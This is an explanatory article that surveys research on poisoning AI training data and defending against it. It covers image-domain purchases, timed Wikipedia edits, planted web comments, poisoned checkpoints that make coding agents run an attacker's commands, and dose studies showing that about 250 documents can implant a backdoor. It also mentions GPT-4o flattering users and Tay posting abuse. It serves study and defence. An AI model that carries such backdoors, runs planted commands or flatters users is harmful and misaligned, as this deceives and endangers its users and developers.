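An attacker can poison a model by controlling only the images. Carlini and Terzis had supplied both the images and the captions in their attack on CLIP-style models. The team instead looked for images an attacker could buy control of and whose existing captions already suited the attack, replaced them in its own copy of LAION-400M, and trained a model on that copy. With 1,000 images replaced, or 0.00025% of the dataset, the model assigned a chosen picture to the class the attacker wanted 60% of the time. In a second test, replacing the same number of images made a safety filter label a chosen picture as unsafe more than 90% of the time. An attacker could buy control of about 40 times as many images for $60, but the team allowed itself a budget of $1,000 to find images with suitable captions.

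The proposed fix is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of a file that changes if any part of the file changes. The publisher adds a hash to each entry in the list, and the download software discards any picture that doesn't match its hash. After the team contacted the maintainers, six of the datasets, including LAION-400M, added hashes, and the team wrote an optional check for the most popular download tool. But three large datasets released after the first version of the paper had no hashes. Hashes also do little if nobody checks them. Two older face datasets had included hashes for years, but only one of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset used them.

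Checking hashes also throws away good data. Of 3.3 million images in a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the original files exactly. Websites routinely resize and recompress pictures, so a strict check would discard the other 1.8 million, nearly all of them presumably harmless. A looser fingerprint that tolerates resizing would keep them, but an attacker can design a picture to match it.

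Carlini and colleagues also checked whether anyone had already carried out the attack, by searching for domains that had changed hands and now served different images. They found one such domain in the 2018 dataset, owned by a reseller that answered every request with an advertisement. They found none in LAION-400M, but that search was less thorough, because about 183 million of the dataset's images had changed by August 2022 and the team inspected only a few thousand domains.

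### Edits timed for a snapshot

Wikipedia forbids developers from crawling its live site and instead publishes regular snapshots of every article. The English snapshot takes nearly a day to make and covers the articles in a predictable order, so an attacker can estimate when the copying will reach a particular article and edit it shortly before. Volunteers often revert vandalism on the live site within minutes, but the false version stays in the snapshot and in every dataset that developers build from it. Carlini and colleagues called this attack frontrunning.

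Researchers estimated how often malicious edits could get into Wikipedia snapshots, without editing any articles themselves. An attack fails if the edit comes after the article is copied, or so long before that a volunteer has already removed it. Using past snapshots, the researchers could usually predict an article's copying time to within about half an hour, and they used 18 months of edit records to estimate how long vandalism survives. They estimated that with the best timing, about 6.5% of malicious edits would have entered the English snapshot. Of the 35 other languages they examined, 22 were easier to poison than English, and estimates for individual languages ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%.

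The calculation behind these figures leaves out Wikipedia's limits on rapid editing and its blocks on abusive users, which would stop anyone from rewriting 6.5% of the site. The figures are more relevant to an attacker who targets a few articles and can try again at each snapshot.

One proposed fix is for Wikipedia to copy articles in random order over a full day. Volunteers take about 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism, so a randomly timed edit would miss the snapshot about 90% of the time (1 − 2.5/24). The other is to hold each snapshot back and apply corrections from trusted editors before release. About half of all reversions happen within five minutes and 90% within a day, so a day's delay would cut the vandalism left after five minutes to a fifth. Wikimedia, which runs the site, acknowledged the weakness, but Carlini and colleagues do not report that it adopted either fix.

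### Comments on other people's websites

Wikipedia supplies 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, an openly published pretraining dataset. About 97% come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. No attacker could buy or vandalise a useful share of so many unrelated sites, but an attacker could post comments on some of them.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a planted comment would end up in a finished dataset. They replaced the comments on pages from Common Crawl with their own text, without posting anything on real websites, and ran the pages through software used to build Dolma 3.

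A comment has to get past three obstacles. The page must have comments at all, and 3.4% of 181,857 pages did. The comment must then survive text extraction, which strips menus and other clutter from the page, and 71.9% survived. Finally, the page must pass the filters. Simple rules on features such as length and repetition let through 28.8% of the pages, a check for English let through 40.4% of those, and a quality classifier let through 47.1% of the remainder, so 5.5% passed all three. Multiplying the three stages gives

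0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

or about 0.13% of attempts on randomly chosen pages. If 250 poisoned documents are enough to plant a backdoor, as researchers found in 2025, an attacker would need about 190,000 attempts. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to 1 million and consider that feasible with automated posting.

Most of the 190,000 attempts would end immediately because the page has no comments, and the attacker would post only about 6,300. But the 3.4% includes pages that accept comments only from registered users. In a separate count, 23% of the pages with comments had a form open to anyone. An attacker who used only those would have to try about 820,000 pages. Some of these sites also have bot protection that the team could not see in the stored pages, which would raise the number further.

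The calculation also combines results from two kinds of poison. The 250 documents planted a backdoor that made models produce gibberish, but the comments that Graf and colleagues put through the filters were fluent questions and answers. They also compare their 0.13% with Wikipedia's 0.067% to show how much data is at risk, but an attacker would have to try every page in the archive to reach 0.13% of it.

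The wording of a comment made little difference to whether its page passed the filters. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time, compared with 5.5% for pages with planted comments. Having GPT-4.1 revise comments over several rounds, with feedback from the filters, did not significantly improve the pass rate. The filters evaluate whole pages, and a comment of about 37 words is usually a small part of one.

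Advertisements failed completely as a second route into training data, even though anyone can pay to place one on thousands of websites. The team found no text advertisements among more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl. Nearly all the slots were empty, because an advertisement loads only when a browser runs the page's code, which Common Crawl's crawler doesn't do. The team then loaded 10,000 pages with a crawler that does run the code. Most advertisements appeared, but in separate frames whose text the crawler could not read. The few slots with readable text held only automatic suggestions from Google and stray code.

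Some developers have a language model rephrase web pages before training on them, as in Kang and colleagues' experiments. This removes some poison by accident. Graf and colleagues planted four kinds of poison in pages that had passed the filters, then had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the pages in the style of Wikipedia. Gibberish survived in 1.2% of pages and word-for-word repetition in 1.0%. For backdoors meant to make a model give harmful answers, the answer's content survived in 70.0% of pages but the trigger in only 6.7%. Claims that one brand is better than another survived in 65.3%. Rephrasing therefore gives some protection against backdoors but little against propaganda, which doesn't depend on exact wording.

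### From planted comments to a model's preferences

Graf and colleagues tested whether such comments would change a model by training models from scratch on web text containing claims that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They used three pairs of companies. They gave each model pairs of answers that were identical except for swapped company names, and recorded how often it assigned a higher probability to the attacker's version. Clean models did so slightly more than half the time. The team then fine-tuned every model on poison-free chat and safety examples of the ordinary kind, and tested it again.

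The table gives the increase over a clean model of the same size, in percentage points. The poison rates are shares of pretraining tokens.

| Parameters | Before fine-tuning, 0.001% poison | Before fine-tuning, 0.1% poison | After fine-tuning, 0.001% poison | After fine-tuning, 0.1% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 18.6 | 1.8 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 20.1 | 3.1 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 19.6 | 4.2 | 4.9 |
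| 709 million | 11.1 | 20.7 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 19.0 | 2.3 | 2.6 |

Before fine-tuning, the higher poison rate moved every model by about 20 points. At the lower rate, larger models moved further, but they had also seen more poisoned text, so this doesn't show that size made them more vulnerable. Each model trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so the same poison rate gave the smallest about 26,000 poisoned tokens and the largest about 520,000, or roughly 500 and 10,000 comments at about 50 tokens each. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether 250 planted comments would be enough.

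Fine-tuning removed much of the effect, and more of it in larger models. At the higher poison rate, 40% of the shift remained in the smallest model and 14% in the largest. The remaining shifts in the two largest models are so small that they may be due to chance, since each score is based on 20 test questions per pair of companies.

Those results are for comments written as a labelled exchange between a user and an assistant, which a developer could easily filter out. The team also tried the same claims without labels, which made them read more like ordinary comments. These worked almost as well before fine-tuning, raising the largest model's score by 18.2 points. After fine-tuning, the increase was gone (−0.3), so the comments most likely to escape a filter had no measurable effect on the largest finished model. This is encouraging but not decisive, because commercial models are far larger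 than 1.3 billion parameters and go through different post-training.

Graf and colleagues suggest changes for developers and websites. Developers could remove comments before training or filter them separately from the rest of the page, give less weight to pages where anyone can post, and compare successive copies of a page to find text visitors added. Websites could require an account to comment, limit how fast people post, and flag repetitive comments. WordPress runs on 85% of the pages with comments, so a change to its default settings would reach most of them.

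The estimates come from one archive and one set of filters, and the odds could be quite different for a company with its own crawler. They also cover only English. In a language with less text online, the same number of comments would make up a larger share of the data.

### Contractors, users and downloaded models

Post-training data comes from fewer sources than pretraining data, and each has more influence. If 50 contractors contribute equally to a set of 10,000 example answers, each writes 2% of it, a far larger share than a stranger could add to a pretraining set. A contractor needs no technical skill to slant their answers or consistently rank a certain kind of reply higher, and a reviewer may mistake the slant for personal taste.

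Users can also influence a model if the developer trains on their feedback. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered people so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI later said that several changes had probably combined to cause the problem, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to like replies that agree with them, so ordinary ratings can help push a model toward flattery without anyone attacking it.

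Bad data can also get in when developers train AI agents, which carry out tasks such as browsing and programming. To train an agent cheaply, developers record what a stronger model does on live websites and fine-tune a smaller model on that record. If a page misleads the stronger model, the resulting mistakes may become training examples for the smaller one.

Many companies also skip most of the training and download a dataset or a checkpoint (a saved copy of a trained model's parameters). Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trained to betray*, a report from Microsoft's security teams, that poisoned datasets and checkpoints can let an attacker run commands on the victim's computer, which is called remote code execution.

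Three of the report's authors also worked on *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), which measured this danger in coding agents. In a coding agent, the software around the model runs the commands the model produces, often with all the user's permissions. *Kerkoporta* considers an attacker who fine-tunes an open model on poisoned data, publishes the checkpoint as an improved version, and then has no further control over it. The trigger can appear in anything the agent reads while working. The model then issues the attacker's command, and the software runs it.

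The team tested two open models, three agent programs and three harmful goals. In up to 96.2% of triggered cases, the model issued the command and the software accepted it. Planting the backdoor made the models worse at programming, but further training restored most or all of the lost ability, and some poisoned models scored higher on standard tests than clean ones. A company choosing a model by its scores could prefer the poisoned one. Syros and colleagues also found coding agents harder to backdoor than chat models. Their attacker controls the whole fine-tuning process, so the results are weak evidence of what someone could do by only slipping examples into another company's dataset.

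Ordinary security checks cover only part of this risk. Virus scanners are a reasonable first defence against conventional malware hidden in a model file that runs when someone loads the model, according to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026). But a learned backdoor consists only of parameter values, so there is no malicious code for a scanner to find. An attacker may not need poisoned data, either. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes a backdoor made by directly editing fewer than ten neurons of a finished model. Reviewing the training data would not reveal it, though Microsoft found that advanced AI agents could spot the unusual edits.

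### Attempts on real systems

The best-known case is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew within a day because it posted racist and abusive messages. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack by some users. Many of the worst posts came from a feature that let people make Tay repeat their words, which required no learning, but Tay composed others itself. Security writers often cite Tay as an example of poisoning, and it may have been one, but Microsoft did not publish enough detail to show whether users had changed the model or only the conversation it was responding to.

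Chatbots have repeated false claims from the Pravda network, but the evidence suggests that they found them through web search rather than in their training data. The network is a group of about 150 websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages. It published an estimated 3.6 million articles in 2024 but attracts few human readers, which led researchers to suspect that the articles were meant for AI systems. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims from the network, and about a third of the answers repeated them. Some answers linked to the network's articles, but chatbots usually link to pages they have just retrieved, so the links are not evidence that the articles were in the training data. Later in 2025, Alyukov and colleagues found much lower rates in four chatbots, with 5% of answers repeating the disinformation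 and 8% referring to the network's sites, mostly on subjects that better sources had barely covered.

Artists have tried to poison image generators. Nightshade, a free tool that a University of Chicago team released in January 2024, makes small changes to a picture so that a model trained on it learns to associate the caption with the wrong content. In the team's experiments, about 100 altered pictures were enough to corrupt the images a model produced for a single word, such as "dog". People downloaded the tool about 250,000 times in its first five days, so altered pictures have probably reached some training sets. Nobody has shown that these pictures damaged a commercial generator, and in 2025 other researchers presented a tool that detects and removes the alterations.

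Opponents of AI began similar campaigns against language models in 2026. Poison Fountain, which started in January, asks website owners to hide links to an almost endless supply of faulty code where crawlers will find them. Its organisers regard machine intelligence as a threat to humanity and say they want to damage it, according to *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026). A member told *The Register*, a technology news site, that the people behind the project work for large American AI companies. Landymore reports no measured effect on any model and notes that developers may be able to filter the code out.

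The size of pretraining sets is also an obstacle for Poison Fountain. It is an indiscriminate attack, and the damage from such attacks depends largely on the poison rate. For its faulty code to make up 0.1% of a 15-trillion-token dataset, 15 billion tokens of it would have to get through filtering. The web is already full of accidentally buggy programs, and models learn to program despite them.

Members of r/poison, a Reddit forum, have visibly affected an AI system's output, though not through training. The forum opened in January 2026 and had 46,000 followers by August, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). Its members posted a deliberately absurd story that Donald Trump had died of rabies in June. For a while, users who asked the search engine DuckDuckGo whether he was dead received an AI summary that repeated the claim. DuckDuckGo's summaries draw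 on search results, so the posts could have this effect without anyone training a model on them.

Reddit told AdNews it took no action against the forum because the posts were "clearly satire". Reddit's rules concern content that misleads people. The rabies story would fool very few people, but the summary presented it as news. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* treats data poisoning as both a protest and a security concern. Companies have a commercial reason to do something similar. Robbie Ford, a media researcher at Monash University, compared the forum's methods with those of brands that write web pages to influence what AI systems say about them.

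The clearest attacks on the training of a commercial product are the mass false reports to Gmail's spam filter, though their effect isn't publicly known. The lack of a confirmed case involving a large language model is weak evidence that none exists, because a backdoor need not affect ordinary test scores and most companies don't let outsiders inspect their training data. Usually only the developer could confirm a case, since that would require finding the planted text in the training data and showing that a model trained without it behaves differently.

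## How little poisoned data is enough to change a large language model?

In one experiment, 250 poisoned documents, less than 0.0002% of the training text, planted a backdoor in a language model with 13 billion parameters. That backdoor only made the model produce gibberish, and nobody has shown that it would survive the later training that turns a pretrained model into a product. Another backdoor did survive such training and made an AI agent run an attacker's command, but it took about 500,000 poisoned documents to work well.

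### A fixed share of the data

Research on poisoned pretraining data used to measure the amount of poison as a percentage of the training data. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) let an attacker supply 0.1% of the training tokens. They pretrained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each, of which the attacker supplied 100 million. They then fine-tuned every model on helpful and safe answers and trained it on people's preferences between answers, adding no poison at either stage.

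The team tested four attacks. Three were backdoors, meant to make the model produce gibberish, repeat its prompt (which may be private) or comply with harmful requests when the prompt contained a trigger. The fourth had no trigger and biased the model's answers to 100 comparisons, such as the better of two printer brands or the longer of two rivers. All except the backdoor for harmful requests had a measurable effect after post-training. Models with that backdoor often lapsed into incoherent text when the trigger was present, but a safety classifier did not consistently rate them less safe than clean models. The gibberish backdoor worked on up to 100% of prompts containing the trigger, and without the trigger the poisoned models wrote as coherently as clean ones.

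Zhang and colleagues then tested the gibberish attack at lower poison rates. A rate of 0.01% worked about as well as 0.1%, and the attack still clearly worked after post-training at 0.001%, or 1 million tokens.

They thought an attacker could poison 0.1% of the training data, because they calculated that well-timed edits to Wikipedia could poison up to 0.27% of their source dataset. Wikipedia makes up a much smaller share of the newer Dolma 3, for which the same calculation gives about 0.004%. If attackers needed 0.1%, the growth of datasets would be a good defence.

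In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested a similar dose of false medical claims. They replaced 1 million of 100 billion training tokens with 2,000 articles of vaccine misinformation, according to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*. Harmful completions rose by 4.8%, while scores on standard language tests did not change, according to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*. The increase is small, but this attack has no trigger, so it could affect any patient who asks about vaccines.

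Neither result shows whether the poisoning rate or the amount of poisoned data matters. Every model in Zhang and colleagues' experiments was trained on 100 billion tokens, so 0.001% of the data was always 1 million tokens. Separating their effects requires training models on datasets of different sizes.

### 250 documents at every size

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, kept the number of poisoned documents fixed while varying the size of the dataset. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for dividing available computing power between model size and data. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice that amount. The eight combinations of model and dataset used between 6 billion and 260 billion tokens.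 They trained each combination with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, using three random seeds for each number, for a total of 72 models.

The attack was Zhang and colleagues' gibberish backdoor. Each poisoned document began as ordinary text and turned into random tokens after the trigger, and the team scattered these documents at random through the training data. They then had each model continue 300 test prompts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the continuations. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, because the text was noticeably degraded at that level.

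With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the smallest model's standard dataset and 0.00016% of the largest model's. If success had depended on the poisoned share of the dataset, attacking the 13-billion-parameter model would have taken about 5,400 documents. Poisoning 0.1% of that model's dataset would have taken about 155,000.

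During training, models that had processed the same number of poisoned documents also had backdoors of similar strength, regardless of how much clean text they had processed. This was clearest in the runs with 500 poisoned documents.

### Why clean data does so little to dilute a backdoor

The trigger resembles the unused input z in the straight-line example. Clean text never contains the trigger, so training on clean text does little to counteract the link between the trigger and the gibberish. But a real network uses the same parameters for different tasks, so training on clean text can still disturb the link by accident.

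In Souly and colleagues' main runs, models and datasets grew together. Larger models learn more from each example, which could have offset the dilution of the poison and kept the number of poisoned examples needed constant. The extra runs on half and double the data partly test this, because they keep the model the same. The attack's success rate hardly changed, but the amount of data varied only fourfold.

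A second set of experiments kept the model size fixed. The team took partly trained copies of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and continued their pretraining to implant a different backdoor, which made the model switch from English to German. They varied the poison rate from 0.1% to 5%. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples the model had been trained on.

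Souly and colleagues also took three checkpoints trained on 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches of clean text, and trained each one further on batches made up entirely of poison. All three learned the backdoor within four batches, so four times as much clean training made no clear difference. But four batches contained about 4,000 poisoned examples, far more than 250. Packing the poison together may have wasted some of it. In other runs, models needed more poisoned examples when each batch contained a higher share of them. The researchers' tentative explanation is that learning the behaviour takes a certain number of separate gradient steps. The figure of 250 therefore applies to one behaviour and one way of training, but the broader finding is that the number needed depends very little on the amount of clean data.

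### What happens when the poison stops

Further training on clean data can weaken a backdoor. Souly and colleagues trained poisoned Pythia models on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps, and the attack success rate (here, the share of triggered outputs that switched to German) fell slowly. How fast it fell depended on how the poison had been mixed into the earlier data, but they tried only three mixtures, too few to find a pattern.

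Training against the specific behaviour worked much faster. The team fine-tuned a poisoned Pythia model on 2,000 examples of German questions with English answers, which cut the attack's success rate to almost zero. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they had poisoned through fine-tuning, about 100 such examples cut the rate to below 30%. Most real cases would be harder for the defender, since developers who don't know what a backdoor does cannot write examples that contradict it. But developers routinely train models to refuse harmful requests, which may explain why Zhang and colleagues' backdoor for such requests disappeared.

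Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether backdoors from a few hundred documents survive realistic post-training, though later papers sometimes cite them as having shown this. They also warn that more complex behaviours may need more poisoned data than making a model produce gibberish or switch languages. Some backdoors have outlasted safety training, though in the best-known case researchers inserted them by fine-tuning a finished model.

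### Poisoned fine-tuning and preference data

In fine-tuning, a few dozen examples can be enough. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to refuse harmful requests except when the trigger was present, using datasets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They fitted a formula to the results:

success rate ≈ 0.86 × n^(−0.86ᵏ)

where n is the size of the dataset and k is the number of poisoned examples. As k grows, 0.86ᵏ shrinks towards zero and the success rate approaches 86%. To reach 80%, the formula requires about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. If the rate were what mattered, the larger dataset would need 3,000. The team found the formula by searching for simple expressions that fitted the data, and other expressions fit nearly as well, so it is not a law to extrapolate from.

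GPT-3.5 Turbo behaved in much the same way. The language-switching backdoor's success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The learning rate, which sets the size of each gradient step, made a larger difference than dataset size. Raising it sixteenfold reduced the number of poisoned examples needed from 90 to 20. The order of the examples also mattered. When all the poisoned examples came at the start, enough clean fine-tuning afterwards removed the backdoor almost completely.

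Earlier attacks on post-training data also used small numbers of poisoned examples. In 2023 Wan and colleagues needed as few as 100 to make T5, an older language model, treat chosen words and phrases as negative. Rando and Tramèr attacked preference data the same year. An attacker can poison this data by marking a harmful reply as the better one whenever the request contains the trigger. The poison must first affect the model that predicts people's preferences and then, through it, the language model itself. As Souly and colleagues point out, this earlier research did not measure how success changes with the mix of clean and poisoned data, so it does not show whether the number of poisoned examples or their share of the data matters for preference training.

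An attacker who poisons fine-tuning data may not need a trigger. In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) added 10 poisoned examples to 1,000 ordinary ones to make models insert a chosen item, such as a country or a year, into their responses to one kind of writing task. They fine-tuned 12 open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. On a poetry task, the item appeared in 38.8% of outputs on average across 16 versions of the attack. The rate exceeded 70% for 11 of the 12 models under the version that worked best on each. On unrelated tasks, the item appeared in less than 0.5% of outputs on average.

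Mentioning the item five times in each of the ten examples, instead of once, roughly doubled the success rate, so counting documents alone can understate the amount of poisoning. The models also generalised from very few examples. In one version, the poisoned examples contained only seven different years, but the models inserted 39 different years on average. They did not generalise with people's names, and mostly repeated the two or three they had seen.

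These results depend heavily on how the victim trains the model. Sun and colleagues found an average success rate of 43.1% with LoRA, which trains a small add-on, and 4.7% when they trained all the parameters. They suggest that full training dilutes the poison. But their LoRA runs also used a learning rate ten times as high, which may explain some or all of the difference, since Souly and colleagues' results show that a higher learning rate can reduce the amount of poison needed.

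### A backdoor that makes an agent run a command

Making a coding agent run a chosen command is more useful to an attacker than making a model output gibberish. In Syros and colleagues' attack on coding agents, the attacker controlled the whole fine-tuning process. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested an attacker who could only add text to the pretraining data.

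The researchers pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then turned each model into an agent that operates a computer by typing commands. This took three stages, all with clean data: fine-tuning on about 144,000 examples, preference training on safe answers, and reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks. A successful attack made the agent issue a command that would download and run the attacker's program.

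The team compared two triggers: a rare string of characters, which the attacker has to plant in something the agent reads, and an ordinary kind of file path, which can occur in a user's own request. They also wrote the poison in two forms. Demonstrations were invented conversations in which an assistant responds to the trigger with the command. Declarations were ordinary-looking technical documents that state the link between the trigger and the command as fact.

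The team gave the agent each test prompt 32 times and counted the attack as successful if at least one reply contained the command. They chose this rule because a deployed agent may encounter the trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once. The share of all replies containing the command better reflects the risk in a single request. The table gives both figures for the declarations after all three stages of post-training, averaged over three training runs.

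| Parameters | File path, any of 32 tries | File path, single try | Rare string, any of 32 tries | Rare string, single try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

At 4 billion parameters, the file path therefore triggered the attack about half the time in a single try. The two ways of counting also show that the risk was uneven. If every prompt in every 1.7-billion-parameter run had the same 10.9% chance per try, the chance of at least one success in 32 tries would be

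1 − (1 − 0.109)³² ≈ 97.5%

The measured figure was only 51.9%, so the successes must have been concentrated in certain prompts and training runs. The three runs at that size differed only in their random seeds, but their results ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%.

Post-training did not remove the backdoor. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the 32-try success rate with the file path was 30.2% after pretraining, 92.0% after fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. The test after pretraining probably missed much of what the model had learned, because the model did not yet know the conversation format used in the test. The jump after fine-tuning therefore does not mean that the clean examples taught the attack. Without the trigger, the finished poisoned models produced the command in at most 0.06% of replies, and their scores on ordinary tasks were close to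 those of clean models.

### How the doses compare

Hu and colleagues' main attack used 100 million poisoned tokens, about 240 times the 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. Hu and colleagues also tried smaller amounts, but with only one training run for each. The table covers the 4-billion-parameter model and the rare string.

| Poisoned documents | Poisoned tokens | Poison rate | Any of 32 tries | Single try |
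|---|---|---|---|---|
| about 500,000 | 100 million | 0.1% | 20.0% | 3.96% |
| 50,000 | 10 million | 0.01% | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| 2,500 | 500,000 | 0.0005% | 1.4% | 0.07% |

The attack never succeeded in the five runs with 250 poisoned documents, which covered all three model sizes and included the 4-billion-parameter model with the stronger trigger. This is consistent with Souly and colleagues' result, because Hu and colleagues' documents were only about 200 tokens each, so 250 of them contained about 50,000 tokens. The 2,500-document run is a closer match because it used slightly more poisoned tokens than Souly and colleagues' 250 documents, but the backdoor almost never worked. The agent had to produce a specific command and had been through post-training, and the comparison does not show which of these made the attack harder.

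The results for small doses are also noisy. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 40 billion tokens with 50,000 poisoned documents had a 32-try success rate of 20.8% with the rare string. Models of the same size trained on 100 billion tokens with ten times as much poison averaged 4.0%. The extra clean data may have weakened the backdoor, or the first model may have been an outlier. These runs do not show whether a constant number of poisoned documents is enough for an agent backdoor.

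### Are larger models easier to poison?

Several experiments suggest that larger models are more susceptible to poisoning. In Hu and colleagues' experiments with declarations, average success rates rose with model size for both triggers, though all the models had read the same number of poisoned tokens. Zhang and colleagues saw a similar increase for the backdoor that repeats the prompt. In 2024, Bowen and colleagues concluded from fine-tuning experiments that larger models are more susceptible. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes a result in which a model with 72 billion parameters learned a hidden backdoor much more easily than one with 1.5 billion. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) found that a 7-billion-parameter model needed fewer poisoned examples than a 1.5-billion-parameter model of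 the same family, but it tested the larger model with at most four random seeds at each dose of poison.

Other studies found no clear effect of model size. Souly and colleagues' 250 poisoned documents worked about equally well on all their models, although the larger ones had much more clean data to dilute the poison. Sun and colleagues found no significant link between size and success across their 12 models, and Rando and Tramèr found no clear link when they poisoned preference data. At a poison rate of 0.1%, the larger models in Graf and colleagues' experiments lost more of a planted preference for one company over another during fine-tuning than the smaller ones did.

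These results might differ because a backdoor acts only when its trigger appears, while a preference affects answers to ordinary questions, which later training can correct. But this explains only part of the pattern. Zhang and colleagues' backdoor for harmful requests disappeared in post-training, while the preferences they planted survived in models of up to 7 billion parameters. A larger dose does not explain why those preferences lasted longer than Graf and colleagues' did. Zhang and colleagues spread 100 million tokens over 100 comparisons, about 1 million each, while Graf and colleagues' largest model was trained on about 52 million tokens favouring a single company.

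The form of the poison matters. In Hu and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter models, declarations gave a 32-try success rate of 92.7% with the file path, while demonstrations gave 3.2% at the same poison rate. The team suggests that demonstrations teach a way of replying, which clean conversations can overwrite, while declarations teach something closer to a belief. But Zhang and colleagues' gibberish backdoor survived even though they taught it through demonstrations, and Graf and colleagues' most natural-looking comments had no measurable effect on their largest fine-tuned model. Variety may also matter. Hu and colleagues' 500,000 declarations were all different, while Graf and colleagues repeated 40 short texts thousands of times in the training data for their largest model. But variety alone is not enough, because Hu and colleagues' demonstrations were varied too.

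More of the results fit the idea that poisoning survives when little of the clean data contradicts it. Safety training contains many refusals of harmful requests, and it removed the backdoor that made models comply with them. Training on English answers to German questions removed the language-switching backdoor. The clean data in Hu and colleagues' experiment taught the agent to use commands but did not contradict the planted claim, and the declarations survived. Graf and colleagues' case fits less well, because ordinary chat and safety examples probably contain little about the companies involved, though they may teach a model to give balanced answers.

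Larger models have more capacity to memorise rare examples, and they may learn faster from both poison and corrections. If so, greater size would strengthen a backdoor that post-training does not contradict and speed up the removal of one that it does. This would reconcile Hu and colleagues' results with Graf and colleagues', but it remains a hypothesis. Testing it would require training models of several sizes on the same poison and then varying only the amount of contrary data. The two experiments also covered different sizes, and Graf and colleagues' largest model was smaller than two of the three that Hu and colleagues trained.

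### From 13 billion parameters to commercial models

The largest pretraining experiment described here trained a model with 13 billion parameters on 260 billion tokens. Llama 3 was pretrained on 15 trillion tokens, nearly 60 times as many. If 420,000 poisoned tokens were still enough at that scale, they would make up about 0.000003% of the training data. Souly and colleagues' results make it plausible that they would be enough for a simple backdoor measured straight after pretraining, but do not establish it.

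Commercial training also includes steps that these experiments left out or simplified. Many developers now add a stage between pretraining and post-training that uses more high-quality data, and Hu and colleagues note that its effect on poison is unknown. Post-training for a commercial agent is also likely to involve far more than 200 command-line tasks. Because clean training slowly weakens some backdoors, a poisoned document used early in training may have less effect than one used near the end.

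Zhang and colleagues propose that developers measure how little poisoned data is enough by planting harmless backdoors at several poison rates in a large pretraining run, then checking which ones still work in the finished model.

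## Why does pooling data from many sources widen the attack surface?

Every source that contributes to a training set gives an attacker another way in. Suppose each source has a 1% chance of falling into an attacker's hands, independently of the others, and all of them supply the same amount of data. With n sources, the chance that at least one is bad is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

If each source has a 1% chance of being bad and all sources supply equal amounts of data, the expected share of bad data is 1% however many sources are pooled. A hundred sources, for example, include one bad source on average, and it supplies a hundredth of the data.

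| Sources | At least one bad | More than half bad | Expected share of bad data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | about 1 in 5 billion | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | less than 1 in 10⁷⁰ | 1% |

Pooling replaces a small chance that all the data is bad with a large chance that a little of it is. The two are equally bad on average if harm is proportional to the poison rate, but pooling is much better if harm grows with the square of that rate, as average loss does under the small-ε formula. The expected square of the bad share is 0.01 for one source and about 0.0002 for a hundred, or fifty times smaller. This comparison is rough because the formula doesn't hold for a training set that is entirely bad.

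Pooling is dangerous if a fixed number of poisoned documents is enough to create a backdoor, as the experiments with 250 documents suggest for simple backdoors. One bad source that supplies at least 250 documents could then be enough, and the chance that at least one source is bad rises from 1% with a single source to 63% with a hundred. The danger is smaller if each of the hundred supplies only 100 documents, because an attacker then needs three of them, and the chance that at least three are bad is 7.9%.

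### Shared weaknesses and fake identities

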